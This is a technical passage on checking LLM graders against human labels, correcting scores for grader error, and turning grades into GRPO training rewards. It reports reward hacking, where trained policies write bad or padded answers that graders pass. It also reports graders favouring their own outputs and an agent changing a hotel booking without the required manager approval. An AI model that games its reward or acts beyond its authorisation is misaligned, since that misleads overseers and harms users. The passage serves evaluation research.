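It was worth labelling the answers on which the graders agreed, because labelling only the disputed ones would have missed most of DeepSeek's errors. The person sided with DeepSeek in about three-fifths of the disputes. The other two-fifths account for less than half of DeepSeek's errors, so the rest must have been on answers where Claude gave the same wrong verdict.

Finally, the researchers regraded everything with Claude. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every statistically significant difference between the calibration data used by the compression methods stayed significant and kept its direction. The choice of grader therefore didn't affect the study's conclusions. That choice would matter to a company that releases a product only if it scores above 80%, because the same model could pass with one grader and fail with the other. The check's main weakness is that one researcher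 supplied all the human labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

### Criteria that change during labelling

The procedure assumes that people know what they are looking for before they start, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that they often don't. The researchers watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading was also how they worked out many of those criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

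Some practitioners added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some changed the meaning of an existing one. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One practitioner gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad.

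People also read the same criterion differently. All nine practitioners wanted no hashtags in the results, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second person's grades.

This was a small study of an early tool, but it suggests treating the first round of labels as a draft. One participant thought the tool should make everyone review at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Once the team has settled on a criterion, it should relabel the early outputs, and only then label the test part. Otherwise the grader will be counted wrong for not following a rule that the labellers abandoned halfway through.

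### When experts disagree

Qualified people give different answers even when the criterion is settled. In HealthBench's labels, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. This limits how closely any grader can match them, because it can't agree with two physicians who contradict each other.

The limit can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose that for each case there is a verdict most physicians would give, and that each physician independently gives it with the same probability. For two physicians to agree on 77.5% of cases, that probability has to be about 87%. A grader that always gave the usual verdict would then agree with 87% of individual labels. On these assumptions, a grader that only matches the agreement between people still has room to improve. One that exceeds it may be closer to the average opinion than most individuals are, without being a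 better doctor.

Low agreement between people can also make a decent grader look bad. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three graders with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The annotators barely agreed on how comprehensive the models' answers were, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters) of only 0.09. The graders' alpha was 0.41, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the graders were consistent with a pattern that models share, not with human judgment. This may be right, but the human average was itself unreliable. If 0.09 is the reliability of one annotator, a standard formula gives 0.23 for the average of three, and even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. When annotators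 agree this little, it is better to rewrite the criterion before blaming the grader.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models give up a correct position when a user challenges it. Two people labelled 30 answers, and their kappa with each other was 0.395. The grader's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. The study attributes most of the disagreement to borderline cases where a model partly gave in.

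Clearer test items can reduce some of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without these problems and 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Removing the votes of the seven strictest or most lenient physicians lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers weren't the cause. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

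One expert's labels are enough when that person has the authority to settle disputes. The shop's refund manager, for example, can decide what the refund policy means, though a second person should label a subset to catch slips and unclear wording. No single doctor can decide what counts as good medical advice, so several experts should label each output independently, and the team should keep their individual verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that if the team reduces these to one "correct" answer, it can't tell whether a grader made a mistake or agreed with a minority of physicians.

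*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how to use several experts without assuming that any of them is right. Three senior physicians judged a model's answers to 159 questions. The researchers then scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. They accepted the automated grader if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is too generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes a poor grader easier to accept.

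*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a more convincing match between graders and experts than *Beyond Social Pressure* does, because its experts also agreed well with each other. Five experts and a set of model graders judged whether models had memorised a scientific law, whether their proposed law was valid, and how close its structure was to the true one. The graders' kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

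### Grading a model with the same model

Human labels can also help a team decide whether the model that runs its application should also grade it. Hamel Husain, who advises developers on testing AI applications, thinks this is usually fine. *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), on hamel.dev, argues that the grader has a different and narrower job, a yes-or-no decision about one criterion, and that what matters is whether its decisions match human labels. Husain tells developers to aim for high sensitivity and specificity on labelled outputs that they didn't use for tuning, and to try another model only if the first falls short. Adding a second provider can take considerable effort.

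Having a model grade its own answers looks risky because there is evidence that models favour them, even when the criteria are yes-or-no. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular unit tests, then checked their judgements by running the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it passed if GPT-5 had written it as it was if an unrelated model had. Measuring only overall agreement would have missed this bias. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Several other graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both Llama models, showed no such preference on HealthBench.

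Hiding the author's name doesn't solve the problem either. When Ansari and colleagues told medical graders which model had written each answer, the graders favored their own answers slightly less.

Some of what researchers have measured as self-preference is ordinary error. A model that gets a hard question wrong often misses the mistake in anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader favoured both equally, its own authorship couldn't be the reason. In reproductions of four earlier studies, using mostly small or old models, this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. GPT-5's preference for its own programs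 also shrank when they compared programs of similar difficulty, but in most groups GPT-5 was still at least seven times as likely to pass its own failures.

Husain's test is enough for an application that uses one model. All the labelled outputs come from that model, so if the grader is too lenient towards them, its specificity will be low, whether the cause is self-preference or ordinary error. But the shop needs more than this test to compare its current model with a rival. Suppose 20% of each model's replies are bad, and the grader passes 90% of the good replies from both. If it fails 80% of the rival's bad replies but only 60% of the current model's, the rival will score 76% and the current model 80%, even though they are equally good. To detect this, the shop has to label replies from both models and calculate the grader's specificity for each.

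## Correcting a reported score for grader error

A team that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct the pass rate the grader reports. The correction works only if those rates hold for the outputs being scored, and training can change the rates.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Suppose a share t of the support assistant's replies are truly good. The grader has sensitivity q₁, so it passes that share of the good replies. It has specificity q₀, so it wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones. The pass rate p that a team should expect is the sum of the two groups:

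p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)t + (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and t = 0.5, the grader correctly passes 0.45 of all replies and wrongly passes 0.15, so the raw score is 0.60. Grading more replies would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't remove the 0.10 gap between the score and t.

The raw score can be too high or too low. With these error rates, an assistant whose true pass rate is 0.2 scores 0.42, and one whose true pass rate is 0.9 scores 0.84. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only at a true pass rate of 0.75. The grader also makes improvements look smaller. If the true rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the raw score rises only from 0.60 to 0.66, because the formula multiplies t by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 here.

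### Working back to the true rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for t. Subtracting 1 − q₀ from both sides and dividing by J gives

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the support assistant, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, the true rate.

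The formula is undefined when J is 0, as it is for a grader that passes everything. When J is small but not 0, dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimates of p, q₀ and q₁.

Lee and colleagues tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate each grader's error rates and the rest to check the results for six models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw scores never put all six models in the right order in 100 random splits of the data, but the corrected scores did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw order was right in 86 splits, and the correction reduced this to 46 because the estimated error rates were noisy. When the researchers used 40% of the votes to estimate the error rates, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the number of splits with the right order from 61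 to 75.

### How many labels it takes

The corrected score needs a confidence interval that allows for three sources of chance error: the number of outputs graded (n), the number of bad outputs that people labelled (m₀) and the number of good ones (m₁). The variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Running the grader on more outputs shrinks only the first term, so reducing the other two requires more human labels. In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the bias was small.

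Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels, split equally between good and bad outputs, produce an interval shorter than 0.1. The example is unusually favourable because these error rates correct the raw score of 0.3 to exactly 0, so the part of the interval below 0 is cut off. Even with this cut-off, their formula gives a length closer to 0.13. For the support assistant, with a true rate of 0.5, the same 200 labels give a length of about 0.18, and getting below 0.1 would take about 650 labels.

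An equal split isn't always best. If most outputs are good, an error in the estimated sensitivity affects more of them, so the team should label more good outputs. It should also label more of whichever kind the grader gets wrong more often. Lee and colleagues' approximate rule for the ratio is

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

They suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind to get rough error rates. For the support assistant, the rule assigns 107 of 200 labels to bad replies and 93 to good ones, which is hardly better than an equal split. If the true rate were 0.9, it would assign 50 to bad replies and 150 to good ones, and the interval would be about a sixth shorter.

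Finding enough good and bad outputs is hard before anyone has labelled them. The shop can't collect bad replies by taking the ones the grader marked as failing, because the grader would then appear to catch every bad reply.

The team could also ignore the grader and have people label 200 randomly chosen replies. At a true rate of 0.5, that gives an interval about 0.14 long, which is shorter than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues find that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone, and even then it is more precise only over a range of true rates around 0.5. None of the seven graders they assessed this way on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

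### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures the difference between the grader's average and people's average on a labelled sample, then subtracts it from the grader's average on the unlabelled replies. If people pass 50% of 200 labelled replies and the grader passes 60% of the same ones, the grader's pass rate is 10 points too high. A raw score of 60% on the unlabelled replies then becomes 50%. The method doesn't need sensitivity or specificity, so it also works for ratings and other numeric scores.

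A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ that controls how much the grader's scores count:

estimate = (people's average on the labelled outputs) + λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled outputs − grader's average on the labelled outputs).

The estimate uses only human labels when λ is 0 and is the same as the basic method when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. A poor grader gets a λ near 0, so it does little harm, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by the grader's small J, which magnifies errors.

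*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled outputs are a random sample of those being scored. The table applies the variance formulas to the support assistant, with 200 labelled replies chosen at random and a very large number of graded replies.

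| Method | Approximate length of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.18 |
| Human labels alone | 0.14 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.12 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.11 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labels come from an older batch with a different mix of good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues simulated this by keeping the true rate of good outputs at 0.5 in the scored set and varying it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the labelled set. Prediction-powered inference became biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan-Gladen correction did not.

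In the support assistant example, if 75% of the replies in the old labelled set were good, the grader would have passed 75% of them too, because its wrong passes and wrong fails would cancel out. Prediction-powered inference would then make no correction and leave the new score at 0.60. If only 25% had been good, the grader would have passed 45%, and the method would subtract 0.20 from the new score, giving 0.40. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 0.50 in both cases because it measures the grader's error rates separately for good and bad replies.

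That result depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could change these rates. A team that can label a random sample of the outputs it is scoring should use prediction-powered inference. The Rogan-Gladen correction is mainly useful when the team has to rely on older labels.

### Advice from evalstats

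*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to small tests. The accompanying advice is specific enough for a team to follow without the package.

As when checking a grader, the team should tune it on data separate from the labels used for the correction, or the correction will be too small. The team should label at least 30 randomly chosen outputs for each model or prompt it is comparing. Evalstats doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15, partly because *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels.

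The team should then calculate ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's scores and people's. With N outputs, of which people have labelled L, the combined data are worth about

L / [1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)]

human labels. If people label 50 of 1,000 outputs, a ρ² of 0.4 makes the 50 labels worth about 81. Arawjo recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and dropping the grader below 0.2, where the gain in the worst simulated case was only 6%. The support assistant's grader has a ρ² of 0.38, just short of the target.

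Arawjo advises making the correction no matter how well the grader agrees with people. In simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, biased graders produced the most false findings when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. A small, consistent preference for one version of an application barely lowers agreement, but across many outputs it can look like a real difference between versions.

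One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses synthetic data in which a grader favours long answers. A developer tests a plainer writing style on 60 items, and the grader scores it 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, effectively a tie. After a correction based on 15 human labels per version, the plainer style is 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The grader's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, so a developer who checked only agreement would probably have trusted the grader's score and abandoned a useful change.

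### When training changes the error rates

A team that reuses its grader for training may want to reuse the correction too. The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show what could go wrong.

Suppose the shop trains its assistant against the grader. The true pass rate stays at 0.5, but the assistant learns to write bad replies that the grader accepts, so specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Sensitivity stays at 0.9. The raw score is now 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, up from 0.60. The old correction gives

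(0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.60 = 0.67.

The corrected score before training was 0.50, so the shop would report a gain of 17 points even though the assistant hadn't improved. The correction would have increased the false gain, which was 10 points in the raw scores. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the same 10 points and report 0.60, which is also wrong.

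*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives a general formula for this error. When only specificity changes, the error is (1 − t) times the fall in specificity, divided by the old J. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.17. The same fall in specificity causes a larger error if the grader was less accurate to begin with, because the old J is smaller.

Fiedler also gives an example with real data, though it compares two different models and involves no training. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, grading the models' reasoning without seeing their final answers, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with labels for both models' answers correctly put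 Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and no correction fully made up for that.

A grader's error rates can also change between versions of the same product. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents that used the same basic agent program with different models and settings. Three graders judged each agent's proposed fixes to 250 software problems, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' tests. One grader, GPT-6 Sol, passed between 2% and 69% of the fixes that failed the tests, depending on which agent had written them. All three graders tended to pass failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, even on the same problems.

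Li then took 20 pairs of older and newer versions and corrected the newer version's score with the grader's error rates on the older one. The average error in the measured difference between versions rose from 3.8 points to 19.5, and the correction made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. Noise explains part of this, because the graders' J values were low. But in simulations where the error rates didn't depend on the agent, reusing them multiplied the error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the part of the data it graded before a service outage, the error rose only from 3.5 points to 5.2. These agents were separate public releases, so the study doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the grader itself.

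Regrading the shop's old labelled replies wouldn't reveal the problem, because the grader hasn't changed and would give the same verdicts as before. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes checking whether the old calibration still holds for each new policy. For the shop, this means having people label a random sample of the trained assistant's replies and measuring the error rates again.

With the new specificity, the correction gives (0.70 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, the true rate. But J has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, so 200 labels now give an interval about 0.29 wide, twice as wide as the one from the labels alone. The squared correlation has also fallen from 0.38 to 0.19, below the level at which Arawjo advises dropping the grader. The shop would do better to report the pass rate from the new human labels.

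## Turning grades into a training reward

A grader can work well for testing and still be a poor source of reward. A test averages grades over many items, while reinforcement learning compares the grades of several answers to the same prompt and trains the model to produce the better-graded ones more often.

### One training step

Many training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the shop is training its support assistant, and the prompt is the customer's question about returning a kettle. The policy writes four replies, and the grader scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0.

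The procedure first subtracts the group's mean, 0.5, which leaves −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. It then divides by the group's spread, measured as the standard deviation. The squares of the four differences average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The result is called the advantage:

A = (grade − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The procedure adjusts the policy's weights to make the fourth reply more likely and the other three less likely, especially the first. The two replies that scored 0.4 become less likely despite earning partial credit, because their scores are below the group's average.

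Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, give the full formula. Let ρ be a reply's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update. Training maximises the group's average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A] − β × KL.

The clip function moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, raising the fourth reply's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the model before training, and β sets the size of the penalty. Both terms limit how fast the policy changes, but neither depends on whether the grades are right.

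### A false pass in the group

Suppose the fourth reply was fluent and friendly but gave the wrong refund period, 60 days, so it should have scored 0. The table shows how the grader's mistake affects the whole group.

| Reply | Grade given | Advantage | Correct grade | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.33 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.33 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
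| 4 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 0 | −1.51 |

One wrong grade reverses the direction of training for three of the four replies. In a test of 1,000 replies, the same mistake would raise the average by only 0.001.

Training can also amplify a false pass. The update makes replies with the wrong refund period more likely, so they appear in more groups and earn more reward. A false fail tends to do less damage, because the policy writes the rejected reply less often and can shift to other good replies that the grader accepts. But if the grader rejects nearly every good reply, the policy has little to learn from.

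False passes matter most on hard prompts. Suppose the policy gets only 5% of its answers right, and the grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Right answers that pass make up 4.5% of all answers, and wrong answers that pass make up 9.5%, so about two-thirds of the passes go to wrong answers. Training can still work if the grader's errors are random, because a right answer passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so right answers get a higher reward on average. Training goes wrong when one recognisable kind of bad answer passes nearly every time, because the policy can learn to produce that kind. A grader with a specificity of 0.9 could make either kind of error.

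Code graders can have the same problem. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The usual grader runs the query and compares its result with the reference result, but two queries with different meanings can return the same rows. If all of a shop's French customers live in Paris, a query for customers in Paris passes even when the question was about customers in France. The researchers changed the reward to deal with such cases and had experts verify the training data. Their model exceeded the human accuracy of 92.96% on the BIRD benchmark.

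### Why benchmark accuracy is a weak guide

A grader's accuracy on a fixed benchmark measures how often it correctly judges answers collected beforehand. It doesn't show whether a policy could find answers that the grader misjudges and keep producing them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the way researchers measured accuracy affected how well it predicted policy performance.

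*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) also found that existing benchmarks predict trained policies' performance poorly. It recommends testing each reward model on many right and wrong answers from a variety of models, and making the right and wrong answers as similar as possible in everything except correctness. If most of the wrong answers are short, for example, a grader that simply prefers long answers will look accurate, and a policy trained with it would learn to write long answers.

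Both studies are about reward models, so they are indirect evidence about prompted graders, but the reasoning applies to any scorer. For a more relevant check, the shop could have the untrained assistant write 16 replies to each of 50 prompts, then ask people to label only the grader's top-scoring reply to each prompt. Training would reinforce these replies most. If a tenth of them are bad, the grader is less suitable as a reward than its error rate on ordinary replies might suggest.

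### Differences, partial credit and cost

If the grader gives all four kettle replies 0.4, none of them differs from the mean, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Microsoft warns that overly sparse or uniform rewards give weak learning signals. A test can still use a prompt whose replies all get the same score, because a failure on an item that every earlier version passed can show that a change broke something.

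With pass/fail grades, groups containing both a pass and a fail can be rare. If the policy succeeds on 5% of attempts, a group of four has about a 19% chance of being mixed, and a group of 16 has about a 56% chance. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed but need more grading.

Partial credit is another way to get differences in reward between attempts. Surge AI, which builds training environments, found that when Qwen3.5-122B had to pass a task outright to earn a reward, it earned any in four attempts on only 16.8% of the company's training tasks. When the reward was the share of criteria met, the figure rose to 82.7%. This increase overstates the improvement in the training signal, because four attempts that all meet the same half of the criteria earn equal rewards, which leaves no differences to learn from.

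Partial credit also has to reflect how good an answer is. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an attempt to train o4-mini to answer medical questions with a single phrase. The reward was 85% text similarity and 15% exact match, and it stagnated during training. The scores depended more on spelling than on medical accuracy. "Hypopituitarism" scored 0.48 when the reference answer was "pituitary adenoma", while "gallstone ileus" scored only 0.82 because the reference spelled "gall stone" as two words.

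OpenAI's developers then used GPT-4.1 as the grader, giving points for an exact match, a synonym, the same disease family and overlapping terms. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 points, but the model being trained was padding its answers with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. If the correct answer was "aspirin", it might add the dose and a second drug. Padding could raise the score because the grader added up points for different kinds of match.

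The next version assigned each answer to one of six levels of clinical similarity, and that level determined 90% of the score. OpenAI used this grader both to reward the model in training and to test it. On 100 questions outside the training set, the model's average score over three runs rose from 0.67 to 0.72. The developers had tuned the grader with the help of another model, o3, and recommend that experts check it in real applications. Without expert grades for the trained model's answers, the only evidence for the gain comes from the same grader that supplied the reward.

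Cost also limits the choice of training grader. Mao and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 128 questions per step, so 100 steps would produce 204,800 answers. If a language model graded them all at the roughly three cents per verdict that Im paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, grading would cost about $5,900, compared with about $15 for a 500-item test. Microsoft pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs when training and grading together reach $5,000, so a job using a grader that is affordable for testing could hit that limit before training was complete.

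### What testing needs from a score

OpenAI's 0.72 is hard to interpret as a test result. Suppose right answers average 0.98 under its grader and answers naming the wrong variant of the right disease average 0.46. A result of 0.72 could then mean that half the answers are right and half name the wrong variant, or that about 73% are right and the rest are completely wrong. GRPO can learn from the graded scores in either case, but a hospital would want to know how many answers were right. The team could train on the full score and report the share of answers that reached the top level.

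Test scores also have to be comparable over time. If a stricter grader gave the four kettle replies 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their average would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the assistant would seem to have got worse. The advantages would still be −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Adding the same amount to every grade in a group, or multiplying every grade by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages in GRPO. OpenAI could therefore replace its training grader twice during one project, but scores from the three graders aren't comparable.

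Conversely, errors that cancel out in a test don't cancel out in training. The wrong passes and wrong fails balanced in Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy estimate for the solar-cell questions, but as rewards, both would have pushed a policy in the wrong direction.

GRPO can also magnify noise. Shi and colleagues' model grader scored three identical outputs 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Such small differences would average out in a large test, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which turns these scores into advantages of −1.36, 0.34 and 1.02. Those are as large as the advantages produced by real differences in quality. Subtracting the mean without dividing would keep the noise small.

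### Combining several grades

OpenAI's multigraders can combine grades with arithmetic or with functions such as minimum and maximum. For the record with a name and an email address, OpenAI averages the name's similarity score and the email's exact-match score. The table compares that average with two alternatives.

| Record | Name | Email | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
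| Both right | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Misspelled name, right email | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right name, wrong email | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misspelled name, wrong email | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The product and the minimum are the same here because the email score is always 0 or 1. They differ when both scores can be partial. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.7 have a product of 0.42 and a minimum of 0.6. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 increases the product to 0.54 but leaves the minimum unchanged, so the minimum rewards improvement only in the weakest part. The product rewards improvement in every part, but when there are many parts, it can be low even if every score is high. Five scores of 0.9 have a product of about 0.59.

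With two fields, a record with the wrong email never scores higher than one with the right email under OpenAI's average, but with more fields it can. Suppose the record also has a company and a job title, both scored by similarity. One record has the right email but scores 0.6 on each of the other three fields, so its average is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.70. Another has the wrong email but is otherwise perfect, so its average is higher, at 0.75.

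In a group with two records of each kind, the mean is 0.725 and the standard deviation is 0.025. The records with the wrong email get an advantage of +1, and those with the right email get −1. If names and titles are printed in large type and email addresses in small type, the policy can raise its reward by improving on the easy fields, even if it gets more addresses wrong. The signs of the advantages reverse with the product or the minimum.

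The team could keep the average and give the email more weight. To guarantee that a right email always wins, its weight would have to exceed the other three combined. A gate does the same thing more simply. If g is 1 when the output passes the gate and 0 when it fails, and q is the average of the other grades, the reward is

R = g × (0.5 + 0.5q).

The constant gives any output that passes the gate a score of at least 0.5, even if everything else is poor. For OpenAI's two-field example, the formula is email × (0.5 + 0.5 × name). Records with the right email keep the scores they had under OpenAI's average, and all others get 0.

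Gates can stall training. If every record in a group has the wrong email, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing, whereas an average score would at least have taught it to spell names. A team could start by giving partial credit for an almost correct address and add the gate once some attempts are fully right, but forbidden actions need a gate from the start.

Minor faults need only a deduction. Mao and colleagues subtract 0.5 when a reply breaks the required format, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores 0.5. A wrong answer in the right format scores 0, and a gate would have given both replies that score.

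Microsoft combines code and a model grader in ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on business tasks. In one task, a traveller asks for a hotel room away from lifts and ice machines. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains that code compares the final booking and support ticket with the expected records. A model grader checks only whether the agent said that the preference was subject to availability. The agent has to pass both checks, so it fails if it replies politely but never changes the booking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) says the checks accept any valid way of completing a task but reject missing, wrong or extra changes.

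### ThinkingBox as a reward

In October 2026, Microsoft published the results of using ThinkingBox's checks for training. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) describes the work in Korean. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO for 50 steps. They chose 187 training tasks that the untrained model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which made mixed groups more likely. They then ran the model 20 times on each of 507 separate test tasks.

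| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 10,140 | 5,242 (51.7%) | 6,163 (60.8%) |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do. This fits how GRPO works, because with pass/fail rewards, every attempt at a task the policy never completes gets an advantage of zero. The researchers suggest that the policy came to favor approaches that often worked and lost a few that worked only occasionally. That is probably worthwhile for an agent that handles real bookings.

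In one test task from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking, but company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the agent made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20, though PyTorchKR adds that only 19 matched every expected record.

These gains are more convincing than OpenAI's medical result because the grading relied mostly on records rather than the agent's replies, and the test used new tasks. But the same kind of check supplied both the reward and the score, so any requirement it consistently misses would be missing from both. It's also unclear how different the new tasks were. Microsoft's post calls the test out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training data, but the notes accompanying the code disclaim that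 label and describe new tasks in the same areas of business. The researchers didn't release the 187 training tasks, so outsiders can't settle the question.

### Rubrics and factual questions as rewards

Developers have also used rubrics for both training and testing. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) presents a simulated customer-support company built by Surge AI, with 23 tools and expert-written rubrics. Surge AI used this environment to test leading models and to train GLM 4.6 with GRPO. After one pass through the training data, the trained model completed 36.76% of held-out tasks, up from 25.37%. Surge AI also reports gains on benchmarks outside the environment, which are better evidence of general improvement than a higher score on the environment's own tasks.

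*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Its best method improved HealthBench results by up to about 30%, in relative terms, over training with a single overall rating. In that method, the grader saw the whole rubric and returned one score, instead of giving separate verdicts to be combined with a formula. This can work better when criteria overlap, but makes it harder to tell why an answer lost points or to enforce a gate. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, so the models could partly have learned to satisfy rubrics in general.

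Mao and colleagues used the same grader, GPT-4o with the SimpleQA grading prompt, for both training and testing. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions with reference answers, and its prompt sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The researchers used this grader to calculate rewards on 10,000 separate factual questions and to score the SimpleQA test. They also tested the models on AA-Omniscience, another set of factual questions, with a different prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader.

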